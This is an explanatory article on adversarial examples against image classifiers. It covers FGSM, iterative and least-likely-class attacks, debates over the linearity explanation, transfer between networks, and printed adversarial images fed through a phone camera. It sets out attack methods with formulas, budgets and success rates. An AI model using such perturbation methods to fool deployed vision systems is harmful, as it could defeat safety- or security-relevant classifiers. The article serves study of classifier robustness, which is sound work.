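# Adversarial examples in the physical world and what they test in image classifiers

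## How an image classifier can be attacked

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, while a person still recognizes it correctly. The alteration is often too faint to notice. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after a little carefully chosen noise is added. Later experiments produced the effect with printed photographs and 3D-printed objects in front of a camera.

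### Pictures, scores and loss

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Many programs first divide these numbers by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. Both scales are common in the literature, so a reader cannot interpret the size of an alteration without knowing which one applies.

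Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures of vehicles and animals in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet holds over 14 million photographs, and researchers mostly work with a subset of 1,000 categories. At 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size, one colour photograph comes to 268,203 numbers.

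The ImageNet subset has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Classifiers are scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which their first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among their five most probable choices. An attack that moves the correct label from first place to second lowers top-1 accuracy but not top-5 accuracy, so it can look strong by one measure and weak by the other. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the top-5 error of the yearly competition's winners on unaltered photographs fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

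The classifiers in question are neural networks, long chains of simple functions whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. The last function in the chain produces one score per class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes scores a picture 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. These scores convert to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class. The loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a fox.

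### One gradient for training, another for attack

A gradient is a list of slopes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training computes this list for a batch of images, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. With $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the image, $y$ for its true label, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, the rule is

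$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Now each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel value became slightly brighter. The attacker wants the loss to go up, so the sign changes too:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Both gradients come from back-propagation, which works backwards from the loss through the chain of functions. For an attack, it continues to the input. An attacker can therefore use the software that trains a network with hardly any change.

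Without a limit on the perturbation, increasing the loss could turn the image into a picture of something else, or of nothing. Mądry and colleagues therefore write the attack as a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible while $\delta$ stays inside an allowed set. This set usually limits the maximum norm of $\delta$, which is the largest change to any single value in the array. That limit is called the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon).

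If ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel's red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A red value of 250 may end up anywhere from 242 to 255, the top of the scale. On the 0 to 1 scale, the same limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack may change all 268,203 numbers of an ImageNet photograph by 8 at once.

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists two measures of the size of a change besides the maximum norm: the number of altered pixels, and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

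The budget is a rough proxy for the condition that matters, which is that a person still sees the same object. Rotating a photograph of a pig by a few degrees changes many pixel values by far more than 8, but a person still sees a pig. A perturbation also need not be small to threaten security. Serban and colleagues point out that a machine cannot distinguish a small perturbation from a large one, so a conspicuous change that alters the label is as useful to an attacker as an invisible one.

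### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are usually harder on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 categories are so similar that an untargeted attack can succeed by producing the wrong breed of dog. The arithmetic differs only slightly, since a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the true one. A tutorial by Anish Athalye does this by taking a small step that raises the target's log probability, then clipping every pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε. The program repeats both operations until the image stops improving, which makes the attack iterative. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step.

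All of this assumes white-box access, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients and can at most submit images and read the outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe white-box access as a very strong assumption that is useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. But restricting attackers to black-box access offers less protection than it seems to, because according to the report, recent attacks that rely on queries alone typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

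Another black-box attack can be prepared without querying the target. The attacker trains a substitute network, uses full access to it to make adversarial examples, and submits them to the target. An example transfers if it was made against one model and also fools another. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first extensive study of transfer between large models on a large dataset, and the first to examine whether targeted examples keep their chosen label when they transfer. Transfer differs from remaining adversarial when photographed, where the picture changes but the model stays the same.

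### Where the idea came from

Researchers were evading classifiers well before deep networks. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, evaded linear spam filters by changing the text of e-mails. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) then used gradient descent on the input as a general method for attacking any classifier whose score varies smoothly with the input. An evasion attack alters the input to a classifier already in use, without changing its training data.

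In a small demonstration on images, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 100 MNIST digits to tell a 3 from a 7. They then took a 3 that it classified correctly and changed the pixels step by step, up to a total of 5,000 grey levels across the image, or about six per pixel if spread evenly. The classifier reliably classified the result as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. When the researchers added a term that rewarded similarity to real 7s, the attack produced a visible blend of the two digits. That also counts as evasion, but it is a doubtful adversarial example because a person might no longer be sure the image shows a 3.

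Detectors of malicious PDF files were the more practical target. They counted keywords, and an attacker could add keywords to a file but could not easily remove any without corrupting it. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker only a copy of the detector, built from 100 sample files that the real detector had labeled.

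Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their gradients were close to zero over wide regions, which stopped the search after a few steps. Adding the similarity term gave the search a usable gradient again and made evasion far more likely, so a stalled gradient attack was poor evidence that the network was safe.

Szegedy and colleagues, working independently in the same year, found the effect in deep networks for image classification and coined the term "adversarial example". They wanted the image $x'$ closest to an original $x$ that the network would give a chosen wrong label $l$. Solving that directly is very difficult, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out what they did instead, which was to minimise a weighted sum

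$$c \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}_l(x')$$

with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared Euclidean distance from the original. The second is low when the network assigns the label $l$. A large $c$ keeps the picture close to the original but may leave the label unchanged, and a small $c$ changes the label at the price of a larger alteration. The method therefore searches over values of $c$ for the one that gives the closest image with the wrong label, and every trial value requires an optimisation of its own, with many gradient computations.

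Box-constrained L-BFGS, an early attack, was reliable but too slow for making training images in bulk. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) lists the main findings. On ImageNet, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often fooled networks with a different architecture or a different portion of the training data, so an accident in one network's weights is an unlikely explanation. Shallow softmax models, which have no hidden layers, were also vulnerable, so depth was not the cause.

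### Why random noise rarely does the same

Random noise rarely fools a network, even when it is as large as an adversarial change that does. A linear classifier shows why. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x$. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε moves it up or down by that amount, according to the sign of its weight. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With random noise, the direction of each change doesn't depend on the weight, so most of the effects on the score cancel.

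If all the weights have the same size, a change aligned with them shifts the score in proportion to $d$, the number of pixel values, while random noise of equal strength typically shifts it in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The attack therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as the noise on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 518 times as far on a 299 by 299 colour photograph.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, with high probability, the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from an image in a random direction as in the direction where it is closest. The result holds for linear classifiers and for non-linear ones whose boundary does not curve too sharply, and the estimates fitted the deep networks they tested. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform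 $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, obtained the same scaling for two specific kinds of noise.

A network can therefore do well on tens of thousands of ordinary photographs, even with camera grain, and still misclassify most of them after a very small, well-chosen change. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions. The smallest successful perturbation in that subspace is only about ten times as large as the overall minimum, and may still be too faint to see in a complex image.

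### An attack on a system, a test of a network

Researchers make adversarial images for two reasons, which call for different evidence. One is to study security. This requires evidence about what access a real attacker would have, whether the alteration still fools the classifier when the object is seen through a camera, and whether an easier attack would work. Easier attacks often do work. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing gradients.

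The other reason to attack a classifier is to learn what it responds to. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, compare adversarial examples with the optical illusions that psychologists have long used to study how human vision works. For this purpose, an experiment can rely on full access to the network's weights and on images that exist only as files.

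Researchers disagree about what such a test reveals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* takes the early results as a sign that classifiers with excellent test scores have not learned the concepts that determine the correct label. Mądry and colleagues see no reason to expect classifiers to resist an adversary, because training lowers the average loss on images from a given source and that objective does not account for one. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between what people train the network to do and what they assume it will also learn.

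## One gradient step against ImageNet and digit classifiers

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so if they were right, a single gradient would give an attacker the best direction without the long search that L-BFGS carries out. The attack they built on this idea, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), worked on almost every model they tried. Later experiments support only part of their explanation for why it worked.

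### Deriving the attack

For a deep network, the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most within the budget ε is hard to find exactly. FGSM solves an easier problem, in which a straight-line approximation at the original image stands in for the loss. With $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ and $i$ running over the pixel values, the approximation is

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i$$

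The attacker has no influence on the first term, so only the sum matters. Since every pixel value has its own limit, each term of the sum is a small problem of its own. Where the slope $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\varepsilon$, and where it is negative, the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Together these choices give

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

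The paper defines the perturbation as η = ε·sign(∇x J), where J is the loss. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

Under this limit, it is correct to keep only the sign of each slope and discard its size, because each pixel value can change by the full amount regardless of the others. Changing a pixel value with a tiny slope still adds a little to the loss, and leaving it alone would not allow a larger change to one with a steep slope. A limit on Euclidean distance constrains all the changes together, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself.

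The 2014 argument for limiting the change to each pixel concerned precision. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to such small changes. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, later gave a reason that has more to do with labels. Researchers need to know that an altered image still belongs to its original class without asking a person every time. Among MNIST digits on the 0 to 1 scale, he found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel lay 4.8 from the clean version and was still a 4. A Euclidean limit loose enough to allow that noise would also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9. By the maximum norm, the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, because drawing or erasing a stroke changes some pixels a great deal.

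### Where one step is exact

For logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, FGSM involves no approximation. The model computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and converts it to a probability. If $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y s}\right)$$

This loss grows as $ys$ shrinks, so the attacker tries to make $ys$ as small as possible. Since $ys$ is linear in the pixels, the linear reasoning holds for a perturbation of any size. The worst perturbation is $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers $ys$ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM gives the same perturbation, because the gradient of the loss is $w$ times a number with the same sign as $-y$.

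In a model that separates 3s from 7s, every 3 therefore receives the same perturbation whatever its shape, and every 7 receives the negative of it. With ten classes, each class has its own weight vector, and usually no single pattern aligns with all of them, so FGSM is only an approximation even for a softmax model without hidden layers.

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear score gives each value a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes each value by ε = 0.007 on the scale of the inputs. Each change then shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 = 0.00007. If all the shifts have the same sign, they add up to about 10.5. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change at random, the typical total shift is only 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

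In logistic regression, a shift of 10.5 can lower the probability of an image's correct class from 99.3% to 0.4%. The random shift would change the 99.3% by about 0.02 percentage points.

### Results at each budget

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after one FGSM step with ε = 0.007. The perturbation looks like coloured static in the published figure only because it is amplified for display, as Wiyatno and colleagues point out. An ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values to its own scale. On a 0 to 1 scale, that step would be 0.0039.

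Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy measured error rates on test images for the smaller datasets. Several of their results are for maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of a set of linear functions.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3 versus 7 | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
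| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Logistic regression had made errors on only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s.

The budgets are not comparable. The MNIST budget uses the 0 to 1 scale, so 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 grey levels, a change anyone can see. The paper defends this budget by arguing that MNIST pixels mean little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. That defence is reasonable for digits but would not apply to photographs. The CIFAR-10 budget applies after preprocessing that gives the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Only the panda shows that the attack can be invisible, and one photograph doesn't show how often the attack succeeds on ImageNet.

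Other one-step attacks also worked. For example, rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient reliably produced adversarial examples. Because a single step takes little computation, it was practical to train networks on such images, which cut the maxout network's error under this attack to 17.9%.

### The argument from linearity

Before 2014, the usual suspects were extreme non-linearity and overfitting. On that view a network's decision regions contain countless tiny pockets of error, spread through the space of images as the rational numbers are spread among the real numbers. Random test images almost never land in a pocket, yet there is one near every image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues for nearly the opposite:

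1. High dimension is enough to make a linear model vulnerable, as in the worked example.
2. Neural networks are close to linear because engineers want them to be easy to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Maxout units are built from linear pieces. Even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, train best when engineers keep them on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.
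3. A perturbation computed as if the network were linear should therefore fool the network as well.

If the loss is nearly linear, any sufficiently large perturbation that points broadly along the gradient will fool the network. Adversarial examples therefore fill wide regions, and the regions of two networks are likely to overlap, which would explain why an example made for one network can also fool another.

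That explains why two networks are both wrong, but they also tend to assign the same wrong label. The paper's hypothesis is that networks trained on a task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Linear classifiers trained on different parts of a dataset end up with similar weights because learning generalizes. Goodfellow later illustrated this with two logistic regression models whose weights look much alike, even though they were trained on separate subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s.

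If linearity makes networks both easy to train and vulnerable to adversarial examples, resisting those examples requires more strongly non-linear models, which are difficult to train.

### How well the 2014 evidence fits

The success of FGSM is evidence for the linear view, from which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived the attack, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A single step that follows the local slope usually increases the loss even when the loss surface is curved, so a successful step shows that the slope is informative but not how straight the surface is.

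In a more direct check, the researchers moved an image of one MNIST digit, a 4, along the FGSM direction by varying ε. The scores of the ten classes changed linearly with ε over long stretches, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur only in tiny pockets, at least for that network and digit.

To test whether different models make the same mistakes, the researchers made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave the ones it misclassified to two shallow models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final step. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an image by its closeness to stored templates and should behave much less linearly. When they were also wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network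 chose it 54.3% of the time.

The gap goes in the predicted direction, but 54.3% is high for the model that served as the non-linear contrast, since guessing uniformly among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. The paper concludes that the RBF network must also have a strong linear component, because it matched the softmax classifier's label 53.6% of the time. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The agreement could also arise because some digits look alike, so that any reasonable model tends to classify a damaged 4 as a 9. The paper claims only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the common mistakes.

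Across all examples that fooled the maxout network, including those that a shallow model classified correctly, agreement falls to 54.6% for the softmax classifier and 16.0% for the RBF network. These figures imply that about 65% of the examples also fooled the softmax classifier and about 29% fooled the RBF network.

When attacked directly with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, the RBF network had an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. Its confidence depends on how close an image is to a template, so it fades as the image moves away from the training data, while a linear score keeps growing. Given images of pure random noise, the maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them, the softmax classifier for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none. These results are good evidence that linear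 parts produce unwarranted confidence far from the data. They didn't lead to a practical defence, because RBF networks generalize poorly and the deeper versions that resisted attack had high error even on their training images.

If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging over many networks should remove them. To test this, the researchers trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random starting points and averaged them. FGSM against the whole ensemble at ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 91.1%. An attack computed from only one of the twelve still produced an error rate of 87.9% on the ensemble. The networks differed only in their random seed, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between different designs.

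The other rival explanation was that the training objective makes classifiers vulnerable. An ordinary classifier learns only to separate classes, while a generative model learns what the images look like and so might detect that an altered digit is abnormal. The researchers tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that classifies MNIST with an error rate of 0.88% and has gradients an attacker can compute. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate to 97.5%. This shows that being generative is not enough to make a model resistant, though a test of one model can't rule out that other forms of generative training would work.

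### Linear models without adversarial examples

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) challenged the theory most directly, starting with the claim about dimension. Suppose the photograph in the worked example above doubles in height and width while every weight stays at size 0.01. The same attack now moves the score by 42 instead of 10.5. But each original pixel now appears four times, so if the pattern of weights is enlarged along with the picture, the picture's own score also quadruples. The attack is therefore no stronger relative to that score.

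They checked this on MNIST 3s and 7s, enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and adding slight noise. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. It had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. They needed a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to fool it on 99% of the test digits. Spread evenly over the pixels, both perturbations come to about 0.16 per pixel on the 0 to 1 scale, so the large images were no easier to attack despite having more than fifty times as many pixels.

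Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker who follows the gradient has to turn the black half grey and then white, and by then a person would change the label too. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

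A third objection is that the perturbations look different. The one that fools GoogLeNet looks like fine random noise, while the one that fools logistic regression on digits is visible and blurry. To Tanay and Griffin, the digit perturbation looks like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted from it, though the 2014 paper had described it as unrecognizable. If Tanay and Griffin are right, the linear digit classifiers have a milder problem than GoogLeNet, and their failures are poor evidence about deep networks.

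### Boundary tilting

Their alternative starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A pixel near the edge of an MNIST image, for example, is almost always black. A classifier can therefore put a large weight on that pixel with almost no effect on its test accuracy, but an attacker can change the pixel. Geometrically, the decision boundary has tilted until it lies close to the data, and a short step along a direction where ordinary images hardly vary will cross it.

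Suppose the images are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in a useful direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the classifier's boundary towards the second direction, from 10% of a right angle to 90%, makes adversarial examples far stronger. It changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images, so accuracy can fall only slightly.

Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. A classifier that was allowed some training errors hardly changed. One that had to classify every training image correctly relied on accidental patterns, and its weight vector turned 97% of a right angle away from the difference between the class averages. Its adversarial perturbations then looked like barely visible noise, similar to GoogLeNet's, although the classifier was still linear. On the MNIST digits, relaxing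 the penalty on large weights increased the same angle from about 5% to 92% of a right angle, and the weakest penalties also raised test error.

From this they hypothesized that deep networks have adversarial examples because they overfit in a similar way. This inference is much less secure. They had no way to regularize a deep network that would test it, and penalizing large weights stopped working even for linear models once they had rescaled the inputs. Goodfellow reports that a strong enough penalty eventually makes a network resistant, but with relatively poor accuracy on ordinary images. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) takes up the geometric idea and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

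Adversarial examples in untrained networks are harder to explain by overfitting, because random weights have not been fitted to any data. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step is very likely to change the output's sign when the weights are random. The step only has to be about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the input, where $d$ is the number of input values. For 150,528 values, that is about 0.26% of the input's length. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the result to networks of any large width and to deeper networks. These theorems do not rule out that training adds a second source of vulnerability.

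### Steep rather than straight

Other researchers measured how close networks are to linear. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and its output is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through that space crosses from one region to the next. On a strict reading of the linear account, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region.

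The line from the original image to the perturbed one crossed many of the network's linear pieces, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction. Crossing many pieces would not matter if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error above 250%. By contrast, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots of a CIFAR-10 network in which the decision boundary close to many randomly chosen images is approximately straight. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because a boundary can look straight while the scores on either side of it bend.

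Attempts to build resistant networks give a stronger reason to doubt that networks are "too linear". *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) adds a training penalty to improve robustness by making the loss more linear around each image. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. If linearity were the weakness, these networks should be easier to fool.

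The increase in loss predicted by FGSM is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss, which suggests that a model could resist the attack if its loss were less steep. Even a perfectly linear function can be almost flat, so that small perturbations change it little.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested this version of the theory in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defensive methods at many strengths and attacked them with a budget of 0.005 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. Vulnerability rose with the average size of the gradient in nearly the same way for every training method. Penalizing large gradients also helped against iterative attacks, which can follow curves that a single step misses. The gradient at the original image therefore explains much of the vulnerability at this small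 budget. The finding may not extend to the budget of 0.25 that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used on digits, because a straight-line approximation is generally less accurate over longer distances.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also revised the 2014 argument about dimension, which holds the typical weight constant as the number of inputs $d$ grows and so makes the attacker's shift proportional to $d$. In practice, engineers start training with weights that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the shift grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. When the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, trained networks became more vulnerable at about that rate, with no change in ordinary accuracy. Heavier defensive training weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

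Enlarging the images made these networks easier to attack but made no difference to Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, probably because the weights are arranged differently. The linear classifier learned an enlarged copy of its old weight pattern, so neighbouring copies of a pixel reinforced each other and the image's own score grew in proportion to the attack's effect. Randomly initialized weights differ from one pixel to the next, so the contributions of copied pixels partly cancel, while the attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change to avoid cancellation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suspect that trained networks revert to such initial gradients away from their training images. If so, high resolution is harmful only to the extent that training fails to organize the weights.

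The linear account therefore survives only in a narrower form. Many small changes add up, and the slope at the image predicts much of the damage. Montanari and Wu's proof needed only approximate linearity along the gradient, a weaker condition than linearity in every direction around the image. They also note that approximate linearity is compatible with an explanation by non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that small perturbations can reverse.

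### Transfer without shared weights

The 2014 paper's explanation of transfer, that networks trained on the same data learn similar weights, fits large networks less well. Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet classifiers and found their gradients almost at right angles to each other, whereas similar weights should produce gradients that point in similar directions. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) likewise suggests that the similarity of weights may hold only for datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

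The examples still transferred. Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and altered them with one step along the gradient, using its actual values instead of their signs. The attacked network then classified between 1% and 5% of the photographs correctly, and the other four between 7% and 25%. Versions that used the sign transferred somewhat less well. The alterations were large, with a root mean square of about 23 of the 255 grey levels. An iterative attack could fool the attacked network with changes below 2 grey levels, but these transferred poorly. The size of the one-step alterations may partly explain why they transferred, since a perturbation more than ten times as large as necessary can still work when only a small part of it points in a harmful direction for another network.

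Gradient alignment affects how often adversarial examples transfer when researchers control it. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes training eight pairs of small MNIST networks to classify with parallel gradients and another eight pairs with perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. This is better causal evidence than the agreement figures from 2014 because the experiment changed the alignment itself. It doesn't establish that ordinary ImageNet networks have aligned gradients, and Liu and colleagues found that theirs did not.

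Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) studied decision boundaries instead in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. For two fully connected MNIST networks, they searched for attack directions at right angles to one another, within a Euclidean distance of 5 on the 0 to 1 scale. They found an average of about 44 per image, and about 25 of these also fooled the second network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. This fits the 2014 claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions. Between two convolutional networks, however, only about two directions per image transferred, so the size of the shared region depends heavily on the networks' design.

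The boundaries of different models also lay close together. The distance from a digit to the first model's boundary was usually greater than the distance from there to the second model's, so an attack that slightly overshoots the first boundary will often cross both. The boundaries were close even for models as different as logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, and in directions unrelated to an attack.

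Classifiers' decision boundaries can closely match for reasons other than linearity. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, for images from a certain kind of generative model, any two sufficiently accurate classifiers share adversarial perturbations, whatever their internal structure. On some datasets, though, adversarial examples may not transfer between two classifiers that are both accurate and vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which a linear and a quadratic classifier both had adversarial examples, but the examples made against one did not fool the other.

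## Printed adversarial images photographed with a phone

In all the attacks described so far, the classifier received a file in which the attacker had chosen every pixel value exactly. An attacker doesn't have that control when the images come from a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the new photos with the network they had attacked. Many of the images still fooled it. But the attack that worked best on files was the least effective on printed images, where the crude one-step attack worked best.

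### Two attacks that take many steps

FGSM relies on the slope of the loss at the original image, which may be a poor guide a few grey levels away. The basic iterative method takes small steps and recomputes the slope after each one. It starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_n + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size. The clip function keeps every value within ε of the original and on the 0 to 255 scale, which Kurakin and colleagues used for all their budgets. They set α to 1 and ran the attack for ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. That gives 20 steps at ε = 16 and 10 at ε = 8, enough for a pixel value to reach the edge of its permitted range without making the experiments too slow.

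Suppose a pixel's red value starts at 120 and ε is 16. FGSM moves it to either 104 or 136. The iterative attack may push it up in 12 of the 20 steps and down in the other 8, leaving it at 124. Both attacks can change the value by up to 16, but the iterative one often changes it by less.

The second attack, the iterative least-likely-class method, aims for one particular wrong label. It looks up which class the network considers least probable for the original image,

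$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_c \, p_c(x)$$

and then lowers the loss for that class:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_n - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, y_{LL}))\big)$$

In a well-trained classifier, the least likely class is usually very unlike the true one, so an attack that targets it tends to produce gross errors, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane.

### Which attack works best on files

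Kurakin and colleagues first compared the three attacks digitally against Inception v3, a Google classifier from the same family as GoogLeNet. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and perturbation budgets from 2 to 128.

FGSM cut top-1 accuracy roughly in half at ε = 2. Accuracy then changed little until ε reached about 32, after which it fell towards zero. By ε = 128 the noise had made the images barely recognizable to people too, so errors at that level are weak evidence about the network. The plateau is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss is nearly linear, because larger steps should then keep fooling more images.

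The basic iterative method beat FGSM at ε below 48 and then stopped improving. The least-likely-class method was the strongest of the three and caused most images to be misclassified even at small ε. Kurakin and colleagues kept to ε ≤ 16 in the experiments that followed, because people see a change of that size as slight noise if they notice it at all.

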